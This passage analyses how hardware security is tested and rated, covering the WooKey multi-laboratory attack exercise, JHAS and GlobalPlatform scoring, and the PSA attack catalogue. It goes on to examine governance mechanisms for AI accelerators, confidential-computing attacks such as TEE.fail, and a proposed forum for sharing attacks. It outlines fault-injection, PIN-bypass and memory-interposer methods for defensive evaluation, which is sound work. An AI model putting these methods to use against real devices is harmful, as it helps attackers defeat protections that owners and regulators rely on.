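Outsiders can read many of the tests done on WooKey, a French device for storing encrypted files, whereas for the Infineon chips they could read the certificates but not the tests behind them. In 2019 all ten laboratories licensed under France's national certification scheme attacked WooKey for ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency that runs the scheme. The agency and the laboratories published their findings in *Inter-CESTI* (2020). GlobalPlatform, a standards body, has its attack experts meet under a non-disclosure agreement, but it is more open in other ways. Any member organisation can send experts to the group, and GlobalPlatform publishes a collection of attacks on chips for connected devices, with their scores.

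### Ten laboratories and one device

A WooKey's owner unlocks it by inserting a smartcard and typing two PINs on a touch screen. ANSSI developed the device and had already published its hardware design and source code. Laboratories could therefore start testing without first reverse-engineering it, and ANSSI's experts were well placed to judge their work.

ANSSI gave each laboratory a WooKey with its debugging port open and three reprogrammable cards, along with a locked WooKey and two locked cards. It divided the possible attacks into software and hardware, then deliberately gave software laboratories mostly hardware tests and hardware laboratories more software tests. ANSSI was considering a new certification category for devices that combine software and hardware, and wanted to know whether all ten laboratories could evaluate them.

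The exercise excluded lasers, focused ion beams and chemicals for opening chips, because ANSSI considered attacks that use them too demanding for the French scheme. It also excluded the parts of the smartcards that already had Common Criteria certificates. It is therefore good evidence about software attacks and cheap physical attacks, but not about the invasive attacks that matter at AVA_VAN.5.

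The article covers 15 lines of attack selected from all the tests. One tester noticed that an attacker could reverse a calculation that the device and card used to check the first PIN, and so build a fake card with no limit on wrong guesses. A small circuit board then entered PINs automatically and found a four-digit one in 15 hours. Another tester sent random requests to the core of the operating system. One request let an ordinary program write a zero anywhere in memory, which was enough to switch off the barrier between programs.

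Neither attack gave immediate access to the owner's files. To get those, an attacker would typically have to steal the device or card, return a doctored one, and wait for the owner to type the second PIN.

### Where the laboratories' results differed

At least three tests targeted the lock that stops outsiders from reading the program and keys in WooKey's main chip. One tester used brief voltage disturbances, first to weaken the lock as the chip started and then to get past WooKey's own check that the lock was on. The first step worked in about 1.5% of attempts and the second in about 10%. Together they worked in 0.1%, but each success revealed 16 bytes of memory, and the tester could repeat the attack to read more. Another test also used voltage disturbances, but WooKey's software detected them. A third used electromagnetic pulses and had no success in 150,000 attempts. The tester then began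 a longer series, during which the chip broke.

If ANSSI had seen only the electromagnetic test, it might have concluded that the lock was sound.

One tester fed automatically generated messages to the software that communicates with the smartcard. The messages exercised 70% of the code but revealed no flaw. Another tester disturbed the voltage just as the software was working out the length of an incoming message. The software then accepted a message far too long for the space set aside for it, which gave the attacker a way to take control. The tester demonstrated this with similar code on a development board, using parts that cost about €230. Generated messages alone would probably never have exposed this flaw, because the code failed only when someone disturbed the hardware at the same time. A typing error in WooKey's build settings had also turned off a standard defence against overlong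 messages.

One tester examined WooKey's bootloader with a tool that simulates faults at each decision in the code. The developers had repeated a check three times to stop attackers from loading an old version of the firmware, but the tool found other decisions where a single fault would be enough. On a test board, 17 of 4,000 voltage disturbances succeeded.

These results are more concrete than Boswell's account of inconsistency between laboratories, but they still don't measure that inconsistency cleanly. The testers used different boards and had different amounts of time, such as about 20 person-days to review the cards' code but only four to look for radio signals from the screen. The article generally credits results to "the evaluator", so readers cannot tell which laboratory did what. Its assessment of one side-channel attack gives the days and equipment but no total score, so readers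 cannot tell whether two laboratories would have scored that attack the same, which is the problem JHAS's reference examples are meant to solve.

ANSSI and the laboratories concluded that all ten could carry out software, hardware and combined attacks beyond their own specialisms. The laboratories were partly assessing themselves, but some details support the conclusion. For example, the team that looked for radio signals had no expertise in such attacks, yet it reproduced a known one on a screen cable in a couple of days.

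WooKey's developers then made the device repeat its check on the lock between all stages of startup, and the tester could no longer find a practical way past it. The developers could not repair the chip itself, a commercial microcontroller from the widely used STM32 family. Makers of other products with that chip can learn from the article how to defend them, but attackers can also use it to choose which disturbances to try.

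### GlobalPlatform's attack expert group

GlobalPlatform's Attack Expert Sub-Task Force accepts developers, laboratories and certification bodies from any country if their organisation is a member and they meet the group's conditions on numbers, expertise and confidentiality. It also invites national authorities and other certification schemes. According to GlobalPlatform's *Security Task Force*, the parent body also admits approved government agencies that are not members.

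Eurosmart describes a similar mix of people in JHAS, but only GlobalPlatform's conditions are there for a company to look up.

O'Donoghue, an engineering director at the chip company Qualcomm, chairs the group and described its plans in May 2026. Its members plan to compile a catalogue of hardware and software attacks, devise a scoring method that suits software, and set out the steps of a software assessment. O'Donoghue did not say whether outsiders will be able to read the catalogue. The group will offer only guidance, whereas EU law requires laboratories to follow the JHAS rating guide.

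O'Donoghue complains that people apply the JHAS scoring method, which the group still uses, to products it was never meant for because few other accepted methods exist.

#### Shared keys and remote attacks

Smartcards often contain a secret key that many cards share, so the loss of one key can be disastrous for all of them. Phones and similar devices usually have individual keys, so extracting one harms only that device unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on others. O'Donoghue is therefore more concerned with attacks that scale, especially over a network. The number of samples and the difficulty of removing a chip's package, which both earn points in the JHAS table, hardly matter in a remote attack. Connected devices also get regular software updates, which many smartcards cannot receive.

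The rating guide already gives a lower score when devices share a secret, which partly addresses the point about keys. ENISA and O'Donoghue largely agree on scope. ENISA limits the guide to smartcards and similar devices and excludes "applications specific only to hardware or software". ENISA (2025) drew up a separate guide for "hardware devices with security boxes", the category WooKey belongs to. Another SOG-IS group, the JIL Embedded Devices Subgroup, contributed to it. The misuse O'Donoghue describes is mostly the fault of people who apply the smartcard table outside its scope, although they may have nothing better.

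#### Software

The guide covers software attacks, but evaluators seldom need to score them. ENISA attributes most of these attacks to errors, and it requires the developer to correct any error the laboratory finds before the product can pass. This is reasonable for the small programs on a smartcard, but a phone has far more code than an evaluator can examine in the time available, and a long list of publicly known flaws to check. O'Donoghue's group wants a way to deal with flaws that a laboratory has found but cannot show to be exploitable.

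Remote attacks get even less attention. ENISA lists them among seven software techniques but has no section on them, though it has sections on five of the others.

#### Attacks in several parts

O'Donoghue overstates the complaint that the method doesn't really consider multi-part attacks, since evaluators score an attack's steps together. The scoring arithmetic supports the complaint better than the guide's wording does.

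O'Donoghue's example is an attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a phone's processor that protects secrets. The attacker exploited four vulnerabilities in turn, and O'Donoghue estimates that each is worth 6 to 8 points for identification. Suppose each takes an expert with standard equipment just under a week. On the current table, one vulnerability scores 2 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, a total of 8. All four together take less than a month and score 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so finding three more vulnerabilities and making them work together adds only one point. If a layman can then run the finished program in minutes, exploitation adds 2 points and the total is 11, in the lowest band.

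Almost every known remote attack on these environments has needed several vulnerabilities, and most vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker. O'Donoghue has a good case that the table undervalues this work. But Qualcomm would also benefit from a method that gave such attacks more points, because its products would pass more easily. And a low score may be right for an attack that anyone can repeat on millions of phones once somebody has written the program.

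O'Donoghue's example is unusual because it used one of Qualcomm's own products, whereas Schröder's JHAS examples used theoretical designs. The vulnerability was already public, so there was little left to protect.

#### AI agents

O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" among the factors that affect how long it takes to find a software vulnerability, but doesn't explain the entry. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could presumably lower scores by reducing the time and skill an attack requires. If an agent let a proficient attacker do in under a day what had taken an expert several weeks, the identification points for time and expertise would fall from 8 to 3.

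O'Donoghue also wants to distinguish general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular developer's products. An agent might supply the general skill more easily than the product experience, in which case a single expertise score would hide the change.

### The PSA Certified attack methods

PSA Certified is a security testing scheme for chips in connected devices. It tests the chip's root of trust, the part that the rest of the device relies on to start safely and protect its keys. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) is a 60-page collection of examples for laboratories, which anyone may read and pass on. GlobalPlatform released it in December 2025, but PSA Certified (2024) had already published an edition with nearly identical contents. The 2024 edition's version history lists non-confidential editions back to September 2019. Eleven organisations are listed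 as its authors, including the chip designer Arm and Serma, one of the laboratories in the WooKey exercise.

Most entries describe an attack and score it, with a reason for each factor. Some also outline how a laboratory might test for it. For example, a voltage or electromagnetic disturbance can make a chip accept unauthorised software when it starts. Unlike ENISA's rating guide, GlobalPlatform suggests a test for this attack. The evaluator runs the chip's signature check repeatedly while varying the power and clock, notes which settings produce wrong results, and then tries those settings while the chip is starting.

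That is still an outline, and a newcomer would have to find the settings and timing for each chip. The scores are the more valuable addition, because JHAS keeps its detailed reference examples confidential. The attack scores 13 if it reveals a key that all devices share, and 20 if the attacker has to repeat the disturbance on every device, because exploitation then takes longer and needs a proficient person with specialised equipment.

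Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. A third version of the example needs two disturbances and scores 23. It gives 6 points for an exploitation time of up to a week, but the document's table gives 4. Either the time or the points must be wrong. If the points are wrong, the total should be 21. The entry on running malicious code remotely repeats the one on reading a flash memory chip, including its score. Neither mistake is serious, but outsiders cannot check JHAS's catalogue for similar ones.

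GlobalPlatform took its points from the JHAS table but left out the factor for open samples. It published a document based on that table five months before the chair of its expert group criticised the method. The scheme's members have reserved the right to change the table if it proves unsuitable.

The document is much less informative about difficult attacks. To pass at level 2, a chip must resist every attack that scores up to 15 points. The limit is 20 at level 3 and 24 at level 4, the highest level the document covers. A chip can therefore pass level 4 even if an attack scoring 25 points succeeds, whereas AVA_VAN.5 requires successful attacks to score at least 31. The document has one short entry on opening a chip and probing its internal memory, which gives a score of 30 and suggests no test. This attack is out of scope unless it reveals a secret that many devices share.

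Arm and the laboratories have published worked ratings mainly for attacks that a smartcard must withstand easily, so these ratings are only weak evidence that JHAS could safely publish the harder examples in its catalogue.

### Open membership and open publication

| | JHAS | WooKey exercise | GlobalPlatform's expert group | PSA Certified document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Experts from certification bodies, laboratories, developers and users; admission rules not public | The ten laboratories licensed under the French scheme | Up to two qualified people per member organisation, plus invited authorities | Eleven organisations wrote the 2024 edition; anyone may comment |
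| What outsiders can read | Scoring rules and outlines of attacks | Methods, equipment, results and fixes | Aims and criticisms; a catalogue is planned | Attack descriptions, scores with reasons and some tests |
| Who benefits most | Members, and customers through better testing | ANSSI, the laboratories and makers of similar devices | Members, especially those with software-heavy products | Developers and laboratories new to the field |
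| What an attacker could learn | Which kinds of attack to look into | How to attack WooKey and perhaps other products with the same chip | Little, unless a member leaks | Which simpler attacks are cheapest and how to approach them |

The WooKey exercise had a fixed list of participants but published the most technical detail, while GlobalPlatform's expert group admits more people and keeps its discussions private. JHAS could therefore admit more laboratories without publishing the catalogue, or publish more examples without admitting anyone new.

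ANSSI could publish so much because it controlled WooKey's design and could correct the software. Smartcard makers often cannot correct the software on cards already in use. A certification body could avoid that problem by commissioning a test chip that nobody sells, having several laboratories attack it, and publishing how their results and scores differed. The public would learn something about the laboratories' consistency without getting instructions for breaking a card in use. A method that worked on the test chip might still work on commercial chips, so the certification body would have to leave out some details.

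The exercise also gives some evidence of how much skilled people gain from published detail. The tester who defeated WooKey's lock started from a published attack on a related chip. Another, who used electromagnetic pulses, took a starting point for the timing from the same work but did not succeed. The published description shortened the search for both testers, as it would for a criminal with similar skills, but they still needed equipment, patience and some luck.

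Wider membership increases the risk that someone will leak a method. GlobalPlatform's limit of two people per organisation prevents any one company from sending a large group, but it does not cap total membership. The published conditions also do not require the contributions that Guerin and Boswell wanted from members. A laboratory with a valuable new technique may therefore prefer to share it at a smaller meeting or keep it secret.

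## AI accelerators: what governance would ask of them and how they are protected today

AI accelerators are the chips that train and run large AI models. Their makers have mostly worried about remote intruders and about one cloud customer spying on another, because an accelerator's owner has had little reason to attack it. Governance functions would give owners a reason. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that if such functions relied on the security components now in use, those components would become much bigger targets and a successful attack could do much more harm.

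### What has to survive in the owner's hands

The simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond means the chip is within 150 kilometres, and in practice closer, since signals in optical fibre are about a third slower.

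An owner can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but can make it look nearer only if someone copies its key into another device near the landmark. The check therefore depends on keeping the key inside the chip, as a bank card must also do.

Even if no one tampers with it, the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but perhaps not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. The check also cannot show who is renting the chip over the internet.

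Signed reports of use need the same kind of key, but the measurements being signed also need protection. The chip would record, say, how much computing it had done, and sign the record. An owner who cannot access the key might still tamper with the counter or its inputs, and the chip would then sign a false number with a genuine key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which addresses this by placing a second chip, the guarantee processor, between the accelerator and the outside world. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator are visible to the guarantee processor, and ideally anyone could inspect its design.

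The third function is a licence that expires. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described a version called "offline licensing", in which the chip stops working when its licence runs out unless it receives a new one. Secrecy matters less here, because the chip only has to check the issuer's signature, which it can do with a public key. But the owner must not be able to replace that key, turn back the clock or counter that measures how much of the licence is left, or bypass the circuit that stops the chip. Payphone cards had a similar problem, because the holder gained by stopping a counter.

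These functions would also fail in different ways. An owner who defeats a licence check by disturbing the chip may have to repeat the attack on every chip each time the check runs, which would be a serious nuisance in a data centre with thousands of chips. A key has to be stolen only once per chip, and the theft may leave no trace in the chip's later reports.

### How much resistance the proposals call for

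*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ties the protection an accelerator needs to its owner's willingness to cheat. It distinguishes owners who have little wish to cheat, owners who would cheat if they expected to get away with it, and owners who would cheat openly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides owners in much the same way. It calls for security against non-invasive attacks, because those could scale to many chips, and for resistance to invasive ones. That resistance can be tamper evidence, which deters owners who fear discovery, or, for owners who don't, an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

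Tamper evidence works only if somebody inspects the chip. A government that has obtained smuggled accelerators will not admit inspectors, so the enclosure itself has to protect the chip against a state. In the FlexHEG design, the enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Any attempt to open it wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key, and can also blow microscopic fuses that leave the accelerator useless.

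Designers can't simply reuse such an enclosure from an existing product. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that accelerators give off far more heat than ordinary computing hardware. The enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. It must also react to tampering while the machine is unplugged, so it needs its own power source. False alarms must be extremely rare, because one could destroy hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a bank can respond to a false alarm in a bank card by replacing the card.

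The defender benefits from the number of chips an attacker would need to defeat. Suppose a state laboratory has 20 benches and can defeat one chip per bench per working day. In a year of 250 working days it would free 5,000 accelerators, enough for a useful cluster. If each chip took a month instead, it would free only 240. Governed chips can therefore be useful even if a state can break them, provided that the attacker has to repeat most of the work on each one. The price of accelerators also helps the defender. Ruining 30 smartcards while learning an attack costs almost nothing, but ruining 30 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $900,000.

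None of this corresponds exactly to a smartcard rating, which does not measure a particular attacker's resources. AVA_VAN.5 would be a sensible minimum for a chip that has to keep a key secret from the chip's owner, but it would not show that the chip could resist a government laboratory.

### What Congress is asking for

The Chip Security Act, the US legislation closest to passing, would require much less than these proposals. It covers exported AI chips and is meant to catch smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the advocacy group American Compass, but it is not yet law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed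 and that leaders expected to release the package within days.

The final wording may differ from the version Representative Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, but that version shows what the sponsors intended. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. The term includes timed location checks, periodic on-site inspections, and statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. An exporter might therefore comply without adding any new function to the chip.

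The amendment also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Congress is therefore not asking for expiring licences or FlexHEG enclosures. Location checks would have to rely on whatever keys and protections the chips already have.

The bill would let the department require companies to report evidence that someone had disabled or spoofed a mechanism. After two years, and annually for three more, the department would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the available protections "at-scale". This estimate is the closest thing in the bill to a smartcard attack rating, and it improves on the smartcard method in one respect, because an amount of money can be compared with what a smuggler stands to gain. But the bill sets no minimum level of resistance to attack and does not require a laboratory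 to attack a chip before it ships.

The planned staffing suggests that the government does not expect to do such work itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing a total of $12 million up to 2031. They would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Their listed duties do not include physical testing, though the department could presumably rely on another agency or make the chip makers pay for it.

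The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a different account from Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor. He said that representatives of NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators and a member of the association, had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. The public argument has been almost entirely about whether a company can build a location check, rather than whether the check would withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

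### What NVIDIA already offers

NVIDIA has since partly settled the first. In December 2025 it presented a monitoring service as optional. Customers install a small open-source program that sends information about each GPU to an NVIDIA portal. The company also said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, has since gained functions for integrity and for attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed statement of its identity and condition.

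On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA gave no date for the requirement and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

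The same article also reports that attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of GPU, and that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. The first limit will matter less as older chips retire. A smartcard laboratory would start by asking whether the system can resist such location spoofing, which the number of GPUs enrolled does not show.

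However well it is written, a program that owners install on their own servers also cannot prove that it has not been altered. It gives an honest company a convenient way to prove that its chips are in place, and it may help a careless one discover that some are missing. Against a dishonest company, its reliability depends on how well the key in the GPU is protected and on whether an inspector follows up when a chip stops reporting.

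### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

The best evidence on how well data-centre hardware resists attackers with physical access comes from attacks on confidential computing, which lets a customer run software on a cloud company's server while keeping the data hidden from the company. The processor encrypts the protected part of its memory, called a trusted execution environment, and signs a report that the protection is on. A governed AI chip would use signed reports in much the same way.

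Two teams showed in 2025 that people with physical access could defeat this protection cheaply. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix developed the TEE.fail attack, using equipment they said cost under $1,000. A team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM, which uses a device costing about $50. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks involve attaching hardware between a server's processor and its memory and exploit a shortcut in how current processors encrypt that memory.

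*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered a key that Intel machines use to certify their own reports. Anyone who holds such a key can make a false report look genuine. On AMD's system, TEE.fail got around a defence that AMD had added against an earlier attack. The TEE.fail team also used stolen keys to undermine the guarantees of NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that AI software could appear to be protected when it was not. They did this through the server's main processor, without breaking into the GPU. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs keep their own memory inside the chip package, where it is much harder to reach. But a customer relies on the whole server, and a sound accelerator could not make up for a compromised processor next to it.

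Intel and AMD both answered that these attacks, which need physical access to the memory connections, were outside their products' threat model. AMD said it planned no fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that AMD has made selective changes against some attacks on memory, partly because some of them can be carried out with software alone.

The exclusion is defensible for the market these products were built for. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mostly worries about hackers and the occasional dishonest administrator, and the cloud company has guards and cameras. For a governed chip, the exclusion removes the case that matters, because the party under suspicion owns the building where the chip is kept.

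The smartcard scoring table gives some idea of the gap, although it was not designed for server processors. Suppose, generously, that an expert needed more than four months to develop TEE.fail and that a second expert would need just under a week to repeat it. With standard equipment, finding the attack scores 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 and repeating it scores 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The total of 22 is nine points below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Counting the equipment as specialised would raise the total to 26, the same as the generous estimate for EUCLEAK.

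How useful a stolen key is depends on who is checking. A cloud customer often wants to know only that some genuine processor is running the software, so a key from any one machine may be enough to deceive many customers. A regulator with a register of every exported chip can check each chip individually, so a stolen key can hide the absence of only one. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep such a register.

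#### Responses in 2026

Fixing the weakness requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so an update cannot fix machines already sold. *TEE Anchor* notes that an older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because it was slow. According to the paper, waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026.

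An alternative is to have an organisation vouch for the machine. If a reputable operator confirms that the server is in a guarded building, the customer can worry less about someone opening it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) has the related aim of verifying which data centre a protected program is running in. The Chip Security Act's option of statements from a trusted company also relies on an organisation's word. All of these replace some of the chip's resistance to attack with trust in whoever holds it. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a large American cloud company's data centre abroad, but it would be useless for chips held by a smuggler's customer.

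*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a way to extract the root secret of an older generation of AMD server processors using only software. The processors' signing keys derive from that secret, so a machine can prove that it has the latest security updates and still be insecure. This is worse for governance than TEE.fail because nobody has to open a server, and once the attack has worked, an owner could repeat it across a whole data centre with little extra effort.

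### Would a certificate settle it?

It is hard to establish whether any leading AI accelerator, or a security block inside one, holds an AVA_VAN.5 certificate. Certification bodies certify a particular version of a product, often under an internal code name, so finding out means checking the public lists for each block. There are reasons to doubt that a search would find one. In 2017 nearly all the certificates at that level were for smartcards, and the EUCC rules make it hard for other products to get one. A company that leaves physical attacks out of its threat model also has little reason to pay for a test that consists largely of them.

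A buyer who does find a certificate should check what it covers. Many servers contain a separately certified TPM, which protects its own keys but not those in the GPU. A certified key store inside the accelerator would be more useful, and might be enough for a location check. It would not be enough for an expiring licence, because the circuit that stops the chip, and the wiring to it, could lie outside the certified block. Buyers should also check the level of any certificate under FIPS 140-3, which replaced FIPS 140-2, because the lowest level requires hardly any physical protection.

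Certifying a whole accelerator would be slow, and NVIDIA releases a new generation roughly every year. Makers could instead get one security block certified and reuse it across generations, as card vendors build on a certified chip. This would save some work, but moving the block to a new manufacturing process changes its physical behaviour, so a laboratory would have to repeat many of the measurements. ENISA's guide for hardware devices with security boxes may be a better starting point for a FlexHEG enclosure than its smartcard guide.

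Some of the people who could do the testing are already interested. The agenda for a semiconductor security workshop at NIST, the American standards institute, lists a talk called "Hardware Attacks on AI Inference Chips" by Marc Witteman, who founded the Dutch smartcard-testing company Riscure and now works for Keysight, which bought it.

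## A closed attack-sharing forum for governed AI chips

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a group like JHAS in which smartcard laboratories could share their results if they start attacking AI accelerators regularly. The closest proposal is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that governed chips would eventually need an "international body or forum" to settle on a design that different countries trust, watch over production and keep a register of chips. Security researchers could obtain randomly selected devices to attack, and authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would earn rewards for compromising the production process. Aarne and Petrie do not describe competing companies exchanging attack methods in private.

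Other proposals recommend certification or audits but not a forum for sharing attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests certifying the guarantee processor much as similar security modules are certified under FIPS 140-3, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests routine audits against FIPS-like standards written for AI hardware. Auditors would still need a source for their list of attacks. The only precedents for using a closed forum as that source are smartcards and a few comparable groups, so the design below, including its numbers and deadlines, is an inference from them.

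### A possible design

A first version might have about a dozen member organisations: a few companies that design accelerators or the security blocks inside them, a few laboratories with smartcard experience, and certification bodies or government hardware laboratories from the countries that make the chips. Each could send up to two named people, the same limit GlobalPlatform uses.

JHAS includes end users, but a forum for governed AI chips would have to exclude most of them, because the chips must resist attacks by their owners, such as a company with 50,000 governed accelerators. Google is harder to place because it both designs accelerators and runs them in its own data centres. It already knows more about its own chips than the forum could tell it, so it would make sense to withhold details of the other makers' chips that it operates.

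The host needs enough authority to change what laboratories test, but makers will not admit to flaws if the host might also punish them. In the United States, that would make NIST a better host than the Bureau of Industry and Security, although both belong to the Commerce Department. The forum would also need written rules. According to Guerin, JHAS's sister group on methodology had no terms of reference and treated its members as equals, which probably worked because they had known each other for years. Guerin thought newer groups might do better with majority votes than with consensus.

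Members would not all need to see everything:

| Level | What it contains | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Scoring rules, general types of attack, and each certified chip's lowest score | Anyone |
| Members | How an attack works, with equipment, time and a worked score, applied to a theoretical design | Named people at member organisations |
| Case file | Exact settings, analysis software and the names of affected chips | The finder, the affected maker, one other laboratory and the certification body |

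The middle level copies the theoretical designs that Schröder used for JHAS. The case file is handled much like developers' most closely held design secrets, which ENISA says outsiders can usually review only on the developer's premises.

Suppose a laboratory finds that a laser pulse makes an accelerator accept an expired licence. It would tell the maker and the host, and a second laboratory would have 60 days to repeat the attack. Members would then score it, and the certification bodies would set a date from which every new evaluation must consider it. A trial period before that date would show whether different laboratories get the same result. The forum could copy the smartcard procedure in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), which has separate sections on adding attacks to a test plan, removing them and tuning them.

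Chips already in data centres are harder to fix. If the flaw is in firmware, the maker may be able to send out an update. If it is in the circuits, the authorities could inspect the chips more often or shorten the licence period, which helps when the owner has to repeat the attack at every renewal. CNAS (2024) considered tamper-evident chips a promising next step where occasional inspections are possible. If neither measure is enough, the certification body would withdraw the certificate, and the owner would have to replace the chips or lose any permission that depended on them.

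### Whether testers need a shared list

The argument for this forum assumes that evaluators need a shared list of attacks to test consistently, that secrecy slows attackers more than defenders, that members can be trusted with the secrets, and that attackers do not already know them.

A state laboratory is the hardest test for all four. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes it from two weaker kinds of attacker. Commercial owners would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government could add side-channel analysis and voltage disturbances, using tools anyone can buy. A state can also rewire a chip with a focused ion beam, probe it, or reverse-engineer the whole design.

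The WooKey exercise supports the first premise, since some testers missed flaws that others found. But there are so few accelerator makers that a government could send every chip to the same laboratory and get consistent results without a forum. Consistent results also wouldn't stop a state from using an attack that every laboratory had missed.

But a single laboratory would miss attacks that others would find. Pooling makes the list longer as well as more uniform, and the smartcard members could start contributing before anyone builds a chip. For example, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator, each checking for a current authorisation. The published design allows about 40,000 transistors per block. Ansari thinks this is tight once designers add defences against side channels and voltage disturbances, based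 on the area these take up in smartcards and payment terminals. JHAS members would know from experience whether that is right.

A bigger difficulty is that there is not yet much testing to share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites academics in the field who say that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Intel said it had internally found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities in one group from 2024, and NVIDIA said it had no programme that paid outsiders for finding bugs. The scope of NVIDIA's confidential computing also excludes the attacks that smartcard testers know best. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists opening the package to probe the connections or memory inside as out of scope.

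JHAS developed in a market where customers insisted on certificates, and Guerin noted that this market pressure made consensus easier. A forum for AI chips is a sound idea, but it would have little to discuss until a law or a large buyer required physical testing.

### Whom secrecy slows down

The second premise looks right when the attacker is a smuggler or a company trying to avoid an export rule. CESTI LETI warned in its 2006 slides that powerful attacks are "not necessarily 'costly'", so a good description of an attack may help such an attacker more than a better laser.

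A state has trained staff, chips to practise on and years to develop an attack. Secrecy also excludes independent researchers like those who found ROCA, EUCLEAK and TEE.fail. Aarne and Petrie make a related argument about production oversight. They accept that obscurity might seem wiser for physical security, but point out that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would already know how the oversight worked, so publishing the details would mostly help independent reviewers.

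That argument carries over only partly to attack methods. Taking part in inspections teaches a state how they work, but not how to get through a particular enclosure without setting off the alarm. Delaying an attack is also useful. A state that could free 5,000 accelerators a year would free 2,500 fewer if it needed six more months to find the method, and newer chips would meanwhile make the rest less valuable. Most of that delay comes from hiding the exact settings and software. Hiding the general idea of an attack adds much less delay and leaves more defenders unaware of it, which is a reason to keep the case file small and include more at the public level.

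### The chance of a leak

Suppose every member has the same probability p of leaking in a given year, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among n members in t years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

JHAS has about 36 members, which makes 360 member-years over ten years. If each member has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is about 30%. If each has a 0.5% chance, it is about 84%. These rates are only illustrative, because nobody has published a leak rate for JHAS or anything like it. With 12 members, the ten-year chances fall to 11% and 45%. If 36 members had to keep a secret for only two years, the chances of a leak would be 7% and 30%.

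Real leaks would not be fully independent, because a government that ordered one of its companies to hand over documents would probably order its other companies to do the same. For a given p, this correlation makes a decade without any leak somewhat more likely, but it also makes several leaks in the same year more likely. The formula also leaves out the risk that an intruder copies the whole catalogue from the host's server.

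Microsoft's Active Protections Program, a comparable programme for software, gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect their customers sooner. Claims Journal (2025) reports that in 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange servers, which led to a global hacking campaign.

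In 2025 hackers used weaknesses in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach more than 400 government agencies and companies, and Microsoft investigated whether another leak had preceded the attacks. According to ProPublica, hackers were exploiting the weaknesses by 7 July, a day before the patch came out, and members used to receive details at least 24 hours before a patch. The timing would fit a leak, but Microsoft said it had several theories.

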